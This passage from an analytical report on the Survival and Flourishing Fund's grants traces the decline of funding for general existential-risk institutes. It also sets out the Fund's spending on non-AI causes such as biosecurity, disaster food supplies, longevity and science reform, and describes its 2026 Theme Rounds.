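The general institutes' share of SFF's money fell from 27% in 2019 and 2020 to about 1% since 2024. The amounts below, in thousands of dollars, include joint projects with BERI under the partner institute and exclude GovAI, which has a narrower subject.

| Institute | 2019–20 | 2021–23 | 2024–26 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 640 | – | – | 640 |
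| Future of Humanity Institute | 258 | 495 | – | 753 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 110 | 182 | – | 292 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 439 | 63 | 53 | 555 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | 247 | 60 | 675 | 982 |

The Future of Life Institute received its last SFF grant in the second half of 2020 and had become a Funder by 2023, so it no longer needed SFF's help.

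The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. Lightcone Infrastructure, citing private conversations, says Oxford University had already frozen the institute's hiring and blocked it from raising money. GovAI had left the institute in 2021 after its head, Allan Dafoe, took a senior post at DeepMind that prevented him from leading a university centre, according to Bergal and colleagues. GovAI has since received more from SFF than the whole institute did. Part of the money that once supported general institutes therefore stayed in the field and went to specialists who had set up on their own.

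The institute's founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, later set up the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which studies humanity's long-term prospects. SFF gave it $170,000 in 2024, with Lightcone as the receiving charity, and $60,000 in 2025. Lightcone had considered creating its own successor to the institute at Lighthaven, informally called an "FHI of the West". It argued that no other institution still gave researchers the freedom and support for such open-ended thinking about humanity's future. These two small grants are SFF's only obvious attempt to support a replacement.

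The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Tallinn co-founded, has had no grant under its own name since 2021. SFF gave the university $280,000 in 2024 for a programme called AI: Futures and Responsibility, another case of money going to a specialised group instead of a general one. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, received its largest grant, $209,000, in the second half of 2020, but only $116,000 in all the rounds since. The table doesn't list reasons for either decline.

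BERI has fared best, perhaps because it supports other people's research. It hires staff and buys equipment for university groups that would find it slow or difficult to do so through their own administrations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $9.6 million with BERI as the receiving charity, but less than $1.0 million was for BERI itself. More than half of BERI's own funding came in 2026, when it received $549,000, including $328,000 from Moskovitz. The only other general institute funded that year was the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, whose $329,000 went through BERI.

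## What has gone to causes other than AI?

SFF's table lists about $27 million for causes other than AI. A quarter of it has gone to biosecurity, and most of the rest to food supplies after a global disaster, scientific reform, longevity, political institutions and human reproduction. Non-AI causes received their largest share of SFF's funding in 2022, when more than twenty recipients shared the money. In 2025 and 2026, most of the non-AI money went to biosecurity and longevity.

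The table below groups the recipients by their main work. Amounts are in millions of dollars, include Matching Pledges and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Cause | 2019–21 | 2022–23 | 2024–25 | 2026 Main Round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | – | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| Food after a global disaster | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Scientific reform | 0.7 | 1.6 | – | 0.4 | 2.7 |
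| Longevity | 0.3 | – | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Political institutions | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Fertility and reproduction | – | 1.2 | 0.7 | – | 1.8 |
| Everything else | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| All non-AI causes | 3.4 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 27.3 |

### Why an AI-minded donor's money reaches other causes

SFF's mission is the survival and flourishing of sentient life, which covers pandemics and ageing as well as AI. AI is Tallinn's first priority, but SFF lets its evaluators support work outside his priorities.

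Projects outside AI, like others, normally need a Speculation Grant to enter a round. Speculators, chosen by Tallinn or one of SFF's advisers, award these grants. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has one, even if its subject is far from their own. One enthusiastic Recommender can be enough for a recommendation.

The S-Process also encourages some variety in grants, even from people who care most about AI. Once a good AI group has most of its budget, they may value the first dollar for a biosecurity group more than the next dollar for the AI group.

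The 2025 round fits this explanation. The Main Track supplied about three quarters of that year's non-AI money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named four members of its panel: MIRI's Bourgon and Soares, the AI podcaster Nathan Labenz, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped build the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. All four are known at least partly for their work on AI, but the two anonymous members may have had other specialities.

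### Biosecurity

Two closely connected organisations account for 83% of the biosecurity money. SecureDNA, which has received $3.2 million, offers software that checks orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences, so that a laboratory doesn't unknowingly make part of a deadly virus for a customer. SecureBio, which has received $2.5 million, works on detecting new pathogens early and on other defences against engineered pandemics.

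| Recipient | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA | $835,000 | $128,000 | $1,500,000 | $692,000 |
| SecureBio | $548,000 | $254,000 | $754,000 | $927,000 |

SecureDNA's first grant went to its own Swiss foundation, but since 2024 SecureBio has been the receiving charity for both organizations' grants. SecureBio has therefore received $4.8 million of SFF's money, nearly twice what SFF has recommended for SecureBio's own work.

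Biosecurity and AI work overlap. SecureBio also tests AI models on handling viruses, because a model that can troubleshoot laboratory work could help someone build a biological weapon. SFF gives SecureBio general support, so the table can't show how much of the money paid for this testing.

The other biosecurity grants are much smaller. 1Day Sooner received $500,000 in the first half of 2022. It represents volunteers for human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect people to test a vaccine. Fønix, a Swedish project to design shelters against extreme pandemics, received $378,000 in 2023. Blueprint Biosecurity, which promotes protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, received $78,000 in 2024.

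SFF came to biosecurity late. Its rounds in 2020 and 2021, during the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, list no organisation that works mainly in the field. The closest is Expii, a mathematics-education company that had developed a contact-tracing app and received $388,000 in the first half of 2021. The table lists that grant only as general support, so it is unclear whether the money was for the app.

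### Food after a disaster

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) has received $3.6 million, more than any other non-AI recipient. It studies how to feed people if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Its proposals include growing seaweed and making sugar from wood.

ALLFED's first grant, in 2019, was $10,000. By 2021 it was receiving two fifths of SFF's non-AI money, and its largest grant, $1,159,000, came in the first half of 2023. It received $113,000 in 2024 and $30,000 in 2025.

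The 2026 round brought ALLFED's funding back to $673,000, with $562,000 from Moskovitz and $19,000 plus a pledge of $92,000 from Tallinn. Tallinn's small share doesn't prove that his advisers remained unconvinced, since joint Funders split costs, but his giving to ALLFED had almost stopped before Moskovitz arrived.

The drop more likely happened because many new AI policy groups competed with ALLFED in the 2024 round, or because the new Recommenders knew less about it, than because its work was less needed. The risk of nuclear war did not obviously decline after 2023.

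### Longevity and reproduction

Longevity was one of SFF's earliest causes. Its largest grant in the fourth quarter of 2019, $160,000, went to the Longevity Research Institute, a non-profit that supported tests of life-extending treatments in animals. Its only related grant between then and 2025 was $103,000 in 2021 to the European Biostasis Foundation, which stores people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

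More than 80% of the longevity money came in the 2026 Main Round. The Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which tests combinations of anti-ageing treatments in mice, received $1,358,000. Less Death, which promotes longevity research, received $753,000. Less Death was also the receiving charity for the Vitalism Charity Project's $220,000 grant in 2025, so the 2026 grant may continue that one under another name.

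The grants related to reproduction have less in common. The Church Lab Meiosis Team, part of Harvard geneticist George Church's laboratory, received $700,000 in the first half of 2023. Meiosis is the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and recreating it in a dish would be a step towards helping people who can't have children. Ovelle Bio, a company that received $667,000 in 2025, is trying to grow human eggs from stem cells. Its grant was the third-largest non-AI grant of that round, even though at least two Recommenders wished to disown it.

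Pronatalist.org, which campaigns for higher birth rates, received $482,000 in the second half of 2022. SFF has not funded it again.

### Institutions and science

The Charter Cities Institute received grants totaling $950,000 in six rounds between 2019 and 2024. It promotes new cities with their own laws and administration, mostly in poorer countries, on the theory that better rules would help them grow. Pronomos Capital, an investment firm in the same field, received $250,000 in 2026 for education and advocacy about self-governing jurisdictions.

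This subject is linked to SFF's work on AI. One aim of the Freedom Track is to preserve self-governing territories so that different places can try different rules for technology, and the Pronomos grant may have come from that aim.

The Center for Election Science has received $577,000, three quarters of it in the second half of 2022. It campaigns for approval voting, in which voters can mark as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most marks wins. SFF says its Recommenders also used approval voting to decide which applications to discuss first in the second half of 2023, when the centre received its last grant.

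Most other political grants outside AI were one-off payments. They include $196,000 for the Constructive Dialogue Institute, which teaches people to talk across political differences, and $172,000 for fp21, which wants to improve how the United States makes foreign policy. Balsa, a small policy group that Mowshowitz founded, received $33,000 in 2024.

Science reformers received most of their money between 2021 and 2023:

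- New Science, which set out to support young biologists outside universities, received $698,000 in 2021.
- The Unjournal, which pays experts to review research publicly without a journal, received $565,000 in 2023.
- Convergent Research received $389,000 in 2022, four years before it became the receiving charity for Oath Technologies and Atlas Computing.
- The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of the results of studies before they are known, received $346,000 in 2022.

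The table lists no further grants in this field until 2026, when the Center for Open Science received $408,000. The center runs a website where researchers can register their plans before a study and share their data afterwards. Better science might help with nearly any risk, but only indirectly, and SFF's evaluators have usually preferred organisations that work on a particular risk.

### From many small grants to a few large ones

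Some of the most unusual grants in SFF's table are from the 2022 rounds. Besides the $20,000 for the Cave Exploration Society, they include $30,000 for AddisCoder, a summer programming school in Ethiopia, $30,000 for a Maine science school's foundation, and $10,000 for the MISE Foundation in Ghana. The Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative, which published instructions for a homemade COVID-19 vaccine, received $13,000.

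All of these are among the six rows that SFF seems to have added later to the list for the first half of 2022. They may have been Speculation Grants that had not led to a recommendation. If so, they reflect the taste of one or two Speculators rather than the whole panel.

The variety in 2022 doesn't depend on them, however. No non-AI recipient received more than $500,000 that year, and the four largest (1Day Sooner, Pronatalist.org, the Center for Election Science and ALLFED) worked on unrelated problems. Biosecurity and longevity together received about 11% of the non-AI money in 2022, compared with 68% in 2025 and 53% in 2026.

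The year 2024 was an exception to this trend. The Initiative Committee's $1 million for the Signal Foundation and $300,000 for Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems, made up over 40% of the non-AI money. Neither grant came from the S-Process, so they reflect the committee's wishes more than the Recommenders'. Biosecurity and longevity received only 15% that year.

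The Foresight Institute received $1,113,000 in 2026, after $306,000 in all earlier rounds combined. It supports work on longevity, nanotechnology and brain science, but also on AI safety, so one could reasonably count part of the 2026 grant as AI work. Moving the whole grant to the AI category would reduce the non-AI share of that year's round from 11% to about 9%.

Funding for non-AI causes almost doubled between 2025 and 2026, but Tallinn's contribution fell from about $3.7 million to $2.4 million. Moskovitz gave about $4.6 million in 2026, which may have let Tallinn spend less on these causes. Tallinn gave SecureBio $754,000 in 2025 and $31,000 in 2026, when Moskovitz gave it $896,000. Without a second Funder, non-AI groups would probably have received more from Tallinn, but probably not $7 million.

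### The Theme Rounds of 2026

In 2026, SFF set up three separate rounds, called Theme Rounds, for climate change, animal welfare, and what it calls human self-enhancement and empowerment. It estimated that each would distribute $2–4 million, so together they could add 22–44% to the total SFF has listed for non-AI causes since 2019.

| Theme | Application deadline | Last day for a qualifying Speculation Grant |
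|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 10 June | 24 June |
| Animal welfare | 24 June | 8 July |
| Human self-enhancement and empowerment | 8 July | 22 July |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to announce the recommendations by the end of November 2026 and pay the money by the end of March 2027. Searches on 4 December 2026 found no results for any of the three rounds.

Each Theme Round has its own Recommenders with experience of its subject. SFF has not published their names or how many there are, though it has published the number for the Main Round's tracks. Companies can apply as well as charities, for either a grant or an investment. Speculators can also steer an application to a Theme Round if they think it has a better chance there, even if the applicant didn't ask.

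In the Main Round, an animal welfare group has to look like a better use of the next dollar than an AI safety group. Theme Rounds have separate budgets, so there it competes only with other animal welfare groups, and the panelists know the field. The drawback is that Tallinn commits money to a subject before anyone has compared the best projects in it with the best ones in other subjects.

**Climate change** has the least history of any theme in SFF's table. The Earth Law Center, which seeks legal rights for ecosystems, is the closest to a regular recipient, with $154,000 over three rounds. SFF invited work on alternative energy, carbon capture, farming, ecosystem restoration and policy. It chose carbon emissions as a focus partly because they are relatively easy to measure, whereas the future environmental effects of AI are hard even to imagine.

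**Animal welfare** follows from the mission because SFF is "highly confident that animals are sentient". The round is open to work such as alternative proteins, campaigns for new laws and research on communication with other species. SFF had hardly funded animal groups before this round. The Sentience Institute, which studies how people extend moral concern to other beings, received $50,000 in 2022, and the Earth Species Project received $111,000 in the 2026 Main Round. The new round's minimum estimate of $2 million is about twelve times the sum of these two grants.

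**Human self-enhancement and empowerment** covers the technology and the ethics of using it. When SFF looked for Recommenders, it asked for people who knew about embryonic stem cells, mRNA treatments, brain-computer interfaces, or preserving and scanning brains. This theme departs less from earlier grants than the others do, because the Church laboratory, Ovelle Bio and the European Biostasis Foundation had already received money for closely related work.

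#### Applicants that work on AI all the same

SFF has not published the applicants' names, but its announcements indicate where AI projects would fit. For climate change, it was particularly interested in using AI to counter the effects of warming, and it noted that AI could speed up clean energy adoption while increasing demand for electricity. For animals, it was interested in how laws and training methods might lead AI systems to consider animals' interests. In the enhancement round, it sought Recommenders for subjects including AI-related human improvement.

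Some Main Round recipients already combine these subjects. The Earth Species Project uses machine learning to study animal communication. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, which tries to make language models more considerate of animals, received $83,000 in 2025 and $457,000 in 2026. If Theme Round grants go largely to groups like these, some of the money will still fund AI work. If they go mostly to seaweed farms, animal charities and fertility laboratories, 2026 will be the first year since 2022 in which SFF's non-AI giving became more varied.
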